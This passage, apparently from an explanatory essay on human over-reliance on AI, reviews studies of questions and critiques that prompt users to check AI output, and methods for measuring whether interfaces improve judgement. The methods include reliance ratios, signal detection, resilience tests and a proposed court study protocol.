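The assumptions group did best on every measure of reliance, but its over-reliance was significantly lower than only the what-if group's. The experiment is therefore evidence that assumptions questions work better than what-if questions, but not that asking questions works better than showing a "Proceed" button. People who answered assumptions questions changed their readiness ratings more often than people who answered no questions, but those changes didn't necessarily make the ratings more accurate.

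The effect was small to moderate. Its size, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

*V* = √(*χ*² / *n*) = √(10.25 / 285) ≈ 0.19

where *χ*² measures how far the results depart from what one would expect if the questions made no difference, and 285 is the number of faulty outputs that the two groups reviewed. With groups of nearly equal size, this means a gap in over-reliance of at most about 19 percentage points. The test also treats all 285 judgements as independent, although each person made three, so the result is less certain than its p-value of 0.008 suggests.

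An additional analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, which adjusts for repeated judgements and differences between people, appears to contradict the main result. It puts accuracy at 33% with assumptions questions, 42% with both types, 52% with no questions and 58% with what-if questions, yet the researchers call this consistent with the unadjusted results. The analysis most likely counted wrong answers as right ones. Subtracting each figure from 100 restores the original order, and the analysis also reverses the unadjusted finding that sound outputs were easier to judge than faulty ones. If the answers were reversed, the assumptions questions may have led to higher accuracy than the "Proceed" button too. But the paper gives conflicting p-values for this comparison (0.002 and 0.33), so this remains uncertain.

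The questions did not measurably increase the workload of the tasks. Participants rated the assumptions questions as less mentally demanding than the two kinds together, but not significantly less demanding than the what-if questions alone.

Ghosh and colleagues report that users rated the what-if questions more helpful than the assumptions questions, although the difference could be due to chance. The group that answered both kinds gave significantly higher ratings than the groups that answered only one, but its over-reliance wasn't significantly lower than any other group's. In separate interviews, 12 people tried assumptions questions, what-if questions and no questions. Six preferred the assumptions questions and four the what-if questions. Seven thought the assumptions questions supported critical thinking best, and five chose the what-if questions. The interviews therefore don't suggest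 that users preferred the less effective questions, though people can find extra questions helpful without catching more errors.

### Why the assumptions questions may have worked

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that assumptions are easier to examine because each step already contains them, whereas a what-if question requires people to imagine a different plan and work out its consequences. The wording of the questions could also explain the difference.

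The app's reviews included many complaints about lost reminders and unreliable syncing. Step 5 of the AI's plan was to emphasise the positives, so the draft described a popular product with minor problems. Participants who opened the assumptions question for that step saw two suggested answers: that highlighting positives maintains the team's confidence, and that a balanced view is more persuasive. This comes close to telling participants what is wrong with the plan.

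The what-if questions had the same wording for every plan and gave no such hints. Someone who considered step 2 the most critical never had to think about step 5. Even if she chose step 5, she was asked what would happen if it failed, and the answer is that the report would improve. The experiment can't show whether the assumptions questions did better because of the kind of thinking they required or because they were more specific.

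Questions about individual steps also don't cover steps that are missing from the plan. In another task, the plan for summarising council minutes left out follow-up actions, which the instructions had asked for, so there was no question about them.

### Critiques next to AI suggestions

An interface can also supply a criticism for the user to consider. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) calls such criticisms provocations. Its provocations were written by AI, were at most two sentences long, and appeared in yellow beside each suggestion. They aren't strictly forcing functions, because a user can ignore them.

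The researchers tested provocations in a tool for making shortlists from a spreadsheet. The AI suggested criteria, such as how specific a charity's grant proposal was, and a provocation might point out that detailed proposals don't guarantee success. Twelve people used the tool with provocations and 12 without. Half of each group shortlisted charities for grants, and the other half chose bad films for a family film night.

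Provocations had no statistically significant effect on how varied the shortlists were, how often people reflected aloud, how reflective they said they had been, or how much they trusted the system. The shortlists did differ more from person to person with provocations. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the typical similarity between two people's charity shortlists was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without. For films, it was 0.55 with and 0.77 without. Each of these groups had only six people, so the differences could easily have arisen by chance.

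Drosos and colleagues base their claim that provocations can induce critical thinking on interviews and on what participants said while working. These comments support the claim that some people thought critically in response to a provocation, but they don't show that provocations led to better choices. The tasks had no correct answers, so the study couldn't measure over-reliance. The researchers identify five factors that shape how people experience provocations: the task's urgency, its importance, the user's expertise, the user's responsibility, and whether the user can act on the criticism.

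### Choosing the moment, the question and the frequency

A designer can combine these findings with the audit of hidden choices described earlier. The resulting procedure is a proposal, not a tested method:

1. Start with the AI choices that would do the most harm if the user missed them.
2. Ask before she commits herself. If she can form her own view, ask for it before the AI's answer appears. If the AI has to make a plan first, ask while changing the plan is still cheap.
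3. Name a specific choice, and ask something that she can answer only by consulting the source or her own goals.
4. Consider what she might answer. If no likely answer would change what she does next, drop the question.
5. Ask only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost, and remove questions that rarely lead anyone to change anything.

For the plan to report on app reviews, a good and a useless question might look like this:

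| | Good question | Useless question |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Step 5 emphasises positives. Which complaints does the product team need to know about, and are they in the draft?" | "Have you checked that this plan meets your needs?" |
| What the user has to read | The reviews and the draft | Nothing |
| Likely result | She finds the complaints about reminders and syncing and asks for a new draft | She clicks "Yes" |

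The interface could show the good question without detecting that step 5 is wrong. Whenever a step selects or emphasises material, a rule could prompt the user to consider what that step might leave out. This rule would also produce a question about step 4, which selects quotations from the reviews.

A specific question can still be useless. Ghosh and colleagues' question about step 1 was what the AI assumed when it planned to sort reviews by theme. One suggested answer was that reviews can be sorted into meaningful themes, which is true but gives no reason to change the plan. AI-written questions can also contain errors. One suggested answer about step 6 mentions a 300-word limit that isn't in the task description.

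To decide how often to ask, a designer has to weigh the errors that users would catch against the good output they would reject. A question is worth asking when

*q* × *g* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *h* × *M* + *c*

where *q* is the probability that the output is wrong, *g* the increase in the user's chance of getting a wrong output right, and *L* the loss if she doesn't. On the other side, *h* is the increase in her chance of spoiling or rejecting a good output, *M* the loss if she does, and *c* the cost of answering.

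The meal experiment gives rough values of 0.19 for *g* and 0.05 for *h*. If both mistakes are equally bad and answering takes negligible time and effort, forcing helps on balance only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If missing an error is ten times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold falls to about 2.6%. Asking a question before every routine edit is therefore likely to do more harm than good, but asking one before a judge relies on a summary may be worthwhile even if the AI is usually right.

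Buçinca and colleagues similarly recommend using forcing functions only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially. They suggest the AI's uncertainty could help identify these cases. Since an AI can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low, the interface should also show questions about high-stakes choices and a small random sample of the rest.

### Whether people will click through or leave

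People can answer a question without thinking or look at their phones during a delay. Ghosh and colleagues found some evidence that their participants did think about the questions. Participants had to answer only one assumptions question per task but answered more on average. Those with what-if questions mostly chose steps that were important to the task, which suggests that they weren't clicking at random. But participants were paid, could earn a bonus for good feedback and answered questions about only five tasks, so someone who sees the same question for the fiftieth time may behave very differently.

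Even in short, paid experiments, some people don't try. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited because, on more than 55% of the questions, they had chosen to remove an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. Excluding them makes sense when studying how forcing affects people who do the task, but it leaves little evidence about people who click through. Designers can make clicking through harder by varying the questions and asking for a detail from the source, though a user in a hurry could get that detail from another chatbot.

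A more serious concern is that users may switch to a tool that doesn't interrupt them. Buçinca and colleagues expect forcing functions to reduce adoption for this reason. Interruptions may be especially unwelcome in writing. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most remedies for over-reliance have been tested on decisions between right and wrong answers, and fewer on writing, where people need uninterrupted flow. One of Ghosh and colleagues' interviewees complained that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

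The harm from losing users depends on where they go. Suppose people accept 48% of wrong suggestions with forcing and 64% without it, as in the meal experiment. If some of them leave for a tool that is otherwise the same, they lose the benefit but are no worse off than before forcing was added. But if the other tool has no source links and they accept 80% of its wrong suggestions, the overall rate is back to 64% once half of them leave. A company selling a writing assistant can't require people to use it, as a court or employer can, so it has more reason to make questions rare and let users turn them off.

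Users' preferences are a poor guide to what helps them, though they may indicate whether users will keep using a tool. In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people judged whether 40 claims were true. They answered first and could then request advice from an AI, which came in one of eight styles. The style they liked most, which offered plausible but tangential context, was not among those with the largest gains in accuracy. Participants requested advice in 77% of cases, so answering first doesn't seem to stop people from wanting the AI's help.

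Ghosh and colleagues' interviewees were fairly open to questions in everyday tools. Ten of the 12 wanted questions about assumptions, what-if questions or both. The other two preferred neither, but one of them said questions about assumptions could still help when they were less certain. Questions are easier to welcome in an interview than under a deadline, but this person's answer suggests offering them on request as well as at important moments.

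### Questions and missing context

A question can make the judge wonder why the driver took part in the robbery, but she won't learn about the threat on page 140 if she only rereads the summary. The best objection to forcing functions is that they may make users put effort into checking without giving them the means to do it.

People who doubt an AI's answer don't necessarily turn to the right source to check it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the participants who hesitated before adopting their chatbot's wrong answers may have sensed a problem but didn't look for outside evidence.

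Questions can prompt people to return to a source if it is close at hand. In Ghosh and colleagues' interviews, participants, including some who had barely looked at the original documents before, often returned to them to answer the questions. One realised that the AI's plan assumed access to information that the documents didn't contain.

Sabouri and colleagues' results suggest that supplying information may help more than asking about it. One of their styles used questions about missing evidence, but a direct answer and a step-by-step explanation were associated with the largest gains in accuracy. The comparison favours direct answers because the researchers based them on verified facts and they were never wrong. Each style also covered a different set of only five claims, so the differences may partly reflect the claims. Sabouri and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

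Because of this objection, an interface shouldn't rely on questions alone when the user lacks the facts to answer them. If it asks the judge about motive, it should also open the parts of the file about motive, including passages the summary doesn't cover. Asking before she sees the summary can also help her spot omissions, but only ones she can anticipate. For example, if she writes that she expects to learn why the driver agreed to take part, she has a reason to notice if the summary leaves that out.

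## Measuring whether an interface improves judgement

An interface improves judgement if it helps people accept good AI output and reject bad output more reliably. To test this, researchers need to know which outputs are bad, so they often use seeded errors, which are faults they put in the output themselves. Acceptance rate, trust in the AI, satisfaction and speed are easier to record, but any of them can improve while judgement gets worse.

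### What acceptance, trust and time leave out

Suppose a lawyer reviews 40 AI-written summaries, 10 of which contain a deliberately inserted error. If she judged them all correctly, she would accept 75%. She would also accept 75% if she accepted all ten faulty summaries and rejected ten sound ones, even though she would have caught no errors and half of her decisions would be wrong.

People's reports of how much they rely on an AI only roughly match what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between self-reported reliance and how often people followed the AI's advice, so the self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Trust can also change without a change in behaviour. PaperTrail, for example, lowered trust but didn't lead to heavier editing. Satisfaction ratings can also mislead, because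 someone who misses an error has no reason to be dissatisfied.

Some questionnaires do predict performance. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, people who described themselves as more critical users of AI were better at judging whether a chatbot's claims were true. But because that questionnaire measures a person's habits rather than the effect of an interface, it is more useful for checking that the groups in an experiment were similar at the start.

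People who take longer to decide may be thinking carefully or may be confused. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Those who explored the evidence with an AI tool that made no recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, while those who only got a recommendation took 28.9 seconds. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

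Accuracy is more informative, and 16 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reported it. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether a user got the right answer by following good advice or already knew it and ignored the AI.

### Answers before and after advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people for an answer before they see the AI's, then let them revise it. This makes it possible to calculate two shares:

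Relative AI reliance = initial errors corrected after right advice / all initial errors followed by right advice

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept after wrong advice / all right answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose a lawyer answers yes/no questions about case files, and the AI disagrees with her on 100 of them. The AI is right on 60 and she is right on 40. If she switches to the AI's answer on 45 of the 60, her relative AI reliance is 75%. If she keeps her own answer on 20 of the 40, her relative self-reliance is 50%.

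Neither measure counts questions on which she and the AI agreed from the start, since nobody can tell whether the AI influenced her final answer. If she and the AI are both wrong, its agreement may make her more confident in her mistake, and the two shares won't show it.

Researchers need to report both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance because a design can raise one while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only highlighted features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

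Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations with 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance went from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a real fall of up to about ten percentage points. The researchers therefore go too far when they conclude, from the lack of a significant fall, that people hadn't simply become more willing to follow the AI.

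People often under-rely on AI in experiments like these. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it correctly disagreed with them, and kept their own right answer in 80% of cases where it wrongly disagreed. A study that measured only over-reliance would have missed the larger problem of under-reliance.

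Asking for an initial answer may itself contribute to this, because people commit themselves before they see the advice. It is also one of the cognitive forcing functions that reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used this kind of procedure, but most AI tools show their output immediately. Researchers can measure the effect by asking only a random half of participants for an initial answer.

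### Relying too much or on the wrong answers

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two sources of mistakes. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or may follow it about the right number of times but on the wrong questions.

The lawyer followed the AI on 65 of the 100 questions, and it was right on 45 of those and wrong on 20. She also kept 15 wrong answers of her own, so she made 35 mistakes. If she had followed the AI 65 times but chosen the best questions for it, she would have made only five. Five of her mistakes therefore come from how often she followed the AI, and the other 30 come from failing to tell good advice from bad.

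Guo and colleagues express each source as a share of what she could gain by deciding case by case:

Reliance loss = (*R* − *M*) / (*R* − *N*)

Discrimination loss = (*M* − *B*) / (*R* − *N*)

Here *R* is the best possible score from choosing between her answer and the AI's (100), and *M* is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as she does (95). *B* is her actual score (65), and *N* is the score she would get by either always or never following the AI, whichever is higher (60). Her reliance loss is 5/40, or 0.125, and her discrimination loss is 30/40, or 0.75.

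The two losses need different remedies. Telling the lawyer how often the AI is right might correct how much she relies on it overall, but she needs evidence about each case to choose when to rely on it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations didn't help because people over-relied on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed it too often, but found that this caused very little loss. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped little.

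A user can have a high discrimination loss without being at fault, because the main version of the method assumes that an ideal decision-maker could always tell who was right, even when nothing in the case would reveal it. Guo and colleagues also calculated a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases, and report that it supported their conclusions.

The method can also identify unsuitable experiments. In another dataset, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker gained little by considering the people's answers as well, so no interface could have shown much benefit from combining the two.

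### Better judgement or more suspicion

When users review finished output, they often have no initial answer to compare with the AI's. Researchers can instead compare how often users reject faulty and sound outputs. Suppose two groups review the same 40 outputs, 10 of which contain seeded errors, and a typical member of each group gets these results:

| Result | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
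| Faulty outputs rejected, out of 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Sound outputs rejected, out of 30 | 3 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 65% |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Threshold (*c*) | 0.77 | −0.29 |
| Cost if a missed error is five times as bad as a false rejection | 33 | 22 |

A's accuracy is clearly higher than B's, but accepting everything would give an accuracy of 75%, almost as high as A's and higher than B's.

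Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell faulty outputs from sound ones and how readily they reject. It assumes that each output strikes the user as more or less suspicious, and that she rejects those above some threshold. Faulty outputs seem more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations:

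*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of faulty outputs that she rejects, and *F* the share of sound ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is about 1.28. For A, *d*′ is *z*(0.4) − *z*(0.1) = −0.25 + 1.28, or 1.03. For B, it is *z*(0.8) − *z*(0.4) = 0.84 + 0.25, or 1.09. The threshold is

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

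and a higher value means that she needs stronger grounds to reject an output.

The sensitivities are nearly equal, so B mainly made users more suspicious. If A's users had lowered their threshold until they also rejected 12 sound outputs, they would have caught about 7.8 of the 10 errors. A notice telling them to be careful might have achieved this without a new interface.

B may still be the better choice. If a missed error counts as five units of harm and a false rejection as one, the total is 6 × 5 + 3 = 33 for A and 2 × 5 + 12 = 22 for B. A is then even worse than rejecting everything, which would total 30.

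This result depends on how common errors are. B catches 40 percentage points more of the faulty outputs and rejects 30 points more of the sound ones. If *q* is the share of outputs that are faulty and *k* the cost of a missed error relative to a false rejection, B is preferable when

0.4 × *q* × *k* > 0.3 × (1 − *q*)

In the experiment, a quarter of the outputs are faulty, so B is preferable if a missed error is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false rejection. If only 5% of outputs are faulty in everyday use, a missed error has to be more than 14 times as bad for B to be preferable. Researchers who seed many errors to save time should therefore recalculate this threshold for a realistic error rate. The recalculation still assumes that people will be equally suspicious when errors are rare, which they may not be.

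The estimates of *d*′ are also very uncertain. If they came from one reviewer per interface, each would have a margin of error of about one. If a user catches every error, *d*′ can't be calculated without a correction, because *z*(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses *d*′ to measure how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones. It corrects for this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials. With this correction, catching ten errors out of ten counts as 10.5/11, or about 95%.

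The conclusion that B only increased suspicion depends on the theory's assumption about how people decide. If users instead either see a fault or guess, the share of faults they actually see is (*H* − *F*) / (1 − *F*), which is 33% for A and 67% for B. On this assumption, B doubled the share of faults that users saw. Researchers can help determine which assumption is right by asking users to point to the fault whenever they reject an output.

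In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and there was no evidence that explanations made them better at telling right advice from wrong.

In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present than people without AI, but sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias and argue that interfaces should preserve people's own standards of evidence. A lower threshold isn't necessarily worse, though. People started out very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and whether they should have been depends on how bad it is to miss a theme compared with reporting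 one that isn't there.

### When the AI gets worse

An AI system can become less reliable, for instance after an update or when people start to use it for a new kind of work. Users who have learned to follow its good advice may go on following it. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a Resilience Stress Test for such cases. (He was not part of the team that studied mouse and keyboard activity.)

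The test has two forms. For occasional bad advice, it compares people's accuracy before and after they saw the advice, using only cases where the advice was wrong. For a lasting decline in the AI's quality, it divides people's performance at each point by their performance before the decline. The loss is the average shortfall in this ratio from 1 over the period, so it reflects both how far performance fell and how long it stayed low. Resilience is 1 minus this loss.

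Liu tried the measures on five existing studies with 1,074 participants in total.

| Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100 | Good moves fell from 69.6% to 20.8% after the AI got worse, then rose to 32.8% |
| Judging art | 244 | Wrong advice reduced accuracy from 51.2% to 34.0% |
| Judging skin conditions | 223 | Wrong advice reduced accuracy from 51.0% to 43.9% |
| Planning trips | 258 | Accuracy was 47.3% before wrong advice and 45.7% after it |
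| Logical reasoning | 249 | A tutorial made people better at assessing their own performance, but not measurably better when the advice was wrong |

For one group in the chess study, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after 20 trials. The group performed at 30% of its earlier level in the next five trials and at 47% in the last five. The average shortfall was about 61%, which gives the group a resilience score of 0.385. The moves that people chose before seeing the advice did not get measurably worse, which suggests that performance fell because they followed bad advice rather than because they got tired.

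In the trip-planning study, people did worse on the more complex plans when the AI was wrong, but most of that difference was already present in the answers they gave before seeing its advice. Without those earlier answers, the result could look like greater vulnerability to bad advice.

A high score can also come from ignoring the AI. In the art study, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. Liu therefore recommends always reporting performance with good advice as well.

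The chess measure uses people's performance with a good AI as its baseline, so a helpful tool can score lower than a useless one. Suppose a tool raises accuracy from 50% to 80% and then fails, and its users ignore the bad advice and return to 50%. The advice has done them no harm, but their resilience is only 50/80, or 0.625. A useless tool that left accuracy at 50% throughout would score 1. Researchers should therefore also report how well people do without AI, so that readers can tell whether bad advice harmed people or they only lost the tool's benefit.

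Liu worked out the measures while examining the same datasets, and nobody has yet used the full test to compare interfaces in a new experiment. The test also only works if researchers know whether each piece of advice was right, and Liu considered only datasets with known correct answers. They could use it in writing tasks to test how people handle false facts, but not to decide whether people should have accepted a change of tone.

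### Work without an answer key

For an essay, a product idea or a judge's reading of a file, researchers have to use less direct measures.

| Measure | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Textual overlap | How much of the AI's text the user kept | Can't distinguish a checked draft from an unread one |
| Expert ratings | How good the result is | May reward the AI's draft, not the user's judgement |
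| Later regret | Whether the user still stands by her choices | She can't regret what she never learns about |
| Agreement with a full reading | Whether more context would have changed the decision | Slow, and people who read everything may still disagree |

Overlap, which Welzel and Vincent used, is easy to measure but doesn't show whether the influence was good. Researchers can use expert ratings to measure judgement if the experts also rate the AI's original draft, without being told which version is which. If the user's version scores higher, her changes improved the text. Researchers should include some weak drafts, because an excellent draft leaves little to improve.

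Measuring regret comes closest to judging a decision by the user's own standards, but a user may regret a decision that was sensible at the time because it turned out badly. A better method is for researchers to return a few weeks later, show her the alternatives and facts that the interface left out, and ask whether she would now choose differently. They should do this for outputs she rejected as well as those she accepted. They also have to include some trivial facts, or she may guess that everything they show her was important.

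The last measure extends Glassman and colleagues' test of sufficient context and is not an established method. One group decides using the interface, and another reads all the material before deciding. If the interface supplies enough context, someone from the first group should agree with someone from the second about as often as two people who have both read everything agree with each other.

Suppose judges decide whether a defendant should go to prison. Two judges who have each read the whole file agree in 85% of cases. Judges with an ordinary summary agree with a full reader in 60% of cases, and judges with a new interface in 70%. The interface has closed

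(70 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 40%

of the gap. Comparing it with 100% agreement would be unfair, because judges differ in their values and sometimes miss things in a long file.

Having the same judge decide twice, before and after reading the file, would be simpler, but her first decision may anchor the second, which would make the interface look better than it is. The test also needs enough cases in which the right decision depends on an easily omitted detail, because in straightforward cases even a poor summary will lead to the same decision as the file.

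### Separating noticing from judging

The share of bad AI choices that a user catches is

*P*(catch) = *P*(notice) × *P*(judge correctly, once noticed)

Counting the errors users catch does not show whether they failed to notice the others or noticed but misjudged them. Suppose users of two interfaces each catch four errors out of ten. Users of the first notice five and judge four of them correctly, so that interface needs to make more choices visible. Users of the second notice all ten but judge only four correctly, so that interface needs to provide more context.

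Researchers can separate noticing an error from judging it after the user has made her decisions. They point to particular choices the AI made, such as a changed word in a contract, and ask whether each is acceptable. If she now rejects an error that she had let through, she probably hadn't noticed it. If she still accepts it, the problem was her judgement or a lack of context. Pointing at something makes it look suspicious, so the researchers have to include sound choices too.

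Asking people to think aloud can show what they notice while they work, but it may make them more attentive than usual. Mouse and keyboard records are less intrusive. Liu and colleagues argue that such records are needed because researchers can't tell from the final result whether someone deliberately decided to rely on the AI or complied blindly. However, the records can show that someone scrolled past a sentence, but not that they read it.

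Researchers should score how well users detect omissions separately from how well they detect other errors. To create an omission, researchers can take a good summary and remove a fact that would change the reader's decision. They should also remove unimportant facts from other summaries, because otherwise a user could get a perfect score by calling every summary incomplete.

### Habits, skills and real work

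A one-hour experiment can't show whether people will still use a feature after six months. By then, they may have stopped opening source links or started answering familiar questions without thinking. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have paid little attention to how reliance develops over time. Even in Benk and Miller's short, 20-trial experiment, people who got a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their standard of evidence between the first half and the second.

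Errors are rarer at work than in most experiments, and people may become less watchful when they seldom find one. Testing an interface at a realistic error rate takes a long time. If 2% of outputs are faulty and someone reviews 50 a day, she will see about one faulty output a day, and observing her judge 20 of them will take about a month of working days.

An interface may improve people's decisions while they use it but leave them worse at the task without it. To detect this, researchers can test users without AI before they start using the interface and again several months later, and compare them with colleagues who worked without it. The test should include both doing the task and finding faults in other people's work, because a person could keep one skill and lose the other.

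Laboratory results may not carry over to the workplace. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and about a third of the studies used a simulated AI. Novices may know too little to catch errors that a professional would see, but professionals may be busier and more inclined to trust their own habits. In Liu's reanalysis, wrong advice did less harm when people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged skin conditions than when non-experts judged art, but the tasks were too different to attribute this to expertise.

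Online participants may also use AI tools without the researchers knowing. Welzel and Vincent excluded seven of their 54 participants for using outside tools, and cite an estimate that 33–46% of crowd workers use language models for writing tasks. If people in both groups of an experiment paste the material into the same chatbot, both groups' answers will partly reflect the chatbot's judgement instead of their own.

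Companies can plant errors in real work, as the Duolingo English Test did with fake alerts. This shows how people behave when they are busy and don't know which item is a test. But someone has to remove each planted error before anyone acts on it, and employees should know that these tests happen, even if they don't know when.

### A study protocol

Suppose a court wants to know whether a new interface helps its judges catch errors in AI-written case summaries. The current interface cites pages. The new one links each phrase to its source and lists important passages that the summary doesn't cover. A study could proceed as follows:

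1. **Set the standard.** Before collecting data, the researchers and the court agree how much worse it is to miss an error than to reject a sound summary, and estimate how often real summaries are faulty. The main result will be the expected cost per summary at that error rate, including the judges' time.
2. **Prepare the summaries.** They collect real AI summaries and have two legal experts check each one against its file. They keep some of the errors that they find and seed others, in separate sets of false statements, misrepresentations and omissions. The experts confirm that each error could change a decision and that the sound summaries contain no serious faults.
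3. **Run a pilot.** A few judges work with the current interface. If they catch nearly everything or nothing, the test is too easy or too hard to show a difference. The pilot also shows how long the task takes. In Welzel and Vincent's pilot, strict time limits led to short, superficial answers.
4. **Assign the judges at random.** One group uses the current interface, another uses it with a prominent warning about errors, and a third uses the new interface. If the new interface does no better than the warning, the court doesn't need to buy it. A fourth group reads the files without AI and provides the decisions for the full-reading comparison.
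5. **Record the decisions.** Judges accept, correct or reject each summary, and name the fault if they find one. They also make the legal decision that the summary is meant to support. A random half of each group with AI writes down what they expect to matter before they see the summary, so that the researchers can measure the effect of answering first.
6. **Test noticing.** When the judges have finished, the researchers point to some of the faulty and sound choices and ask for a verdict on each.
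7. **Continue in normal work.** The court uses both interfaces for three months with a realistic error rate, and removes every seeded error before a judge relies on it. For one week, the researchers increase the number of errors without announcing it, to see how quickly judges adjust. At the end, all the judges review a few summaries against the files without the interface's aids.
8. **Report the mistakes separately.** The results include the shares of faulty and sound summaries that judges rejected, *d*′, the threshold and the cost, with margins of error. They list omissions separately and include judges who hardly used the new features, since some judges will ignore them in practice too.

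The number of judges depends on the improvement that the court wants to be able to detect. If they catch 40% of errors now, an experiment needs about 95 independent judgements of faulty summaries per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. But judgements by the same person tend to be alike. If each judge reviews ten faulty summaries and the correlation between her judgements is 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of

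1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

to about 180 judgements, or 18 judges per group. To detect a rise to 50%, each group would need about 73. The researchers should also draw the errors from a large pool instead of giving everyone the same ten, or they may only learn that the interface helps with those ten.

A court that can't recruit this many judges could have each judge use both interfaces, in random order, on different files. This needs fewer people because it compares each judge with herself. However, what she learns from the first interface, such as a warning, may affect how she uses the second.

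If the new interface adds ten minutes to every review, the court should also test whether a second judge would catch more errors by spending that time on the file. In Berger and colleagues' analysis, a person and an AI judged each case independently, and a second person decided when they disagreed. This was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it needed a second person in 22–49% of cases. It did worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake.
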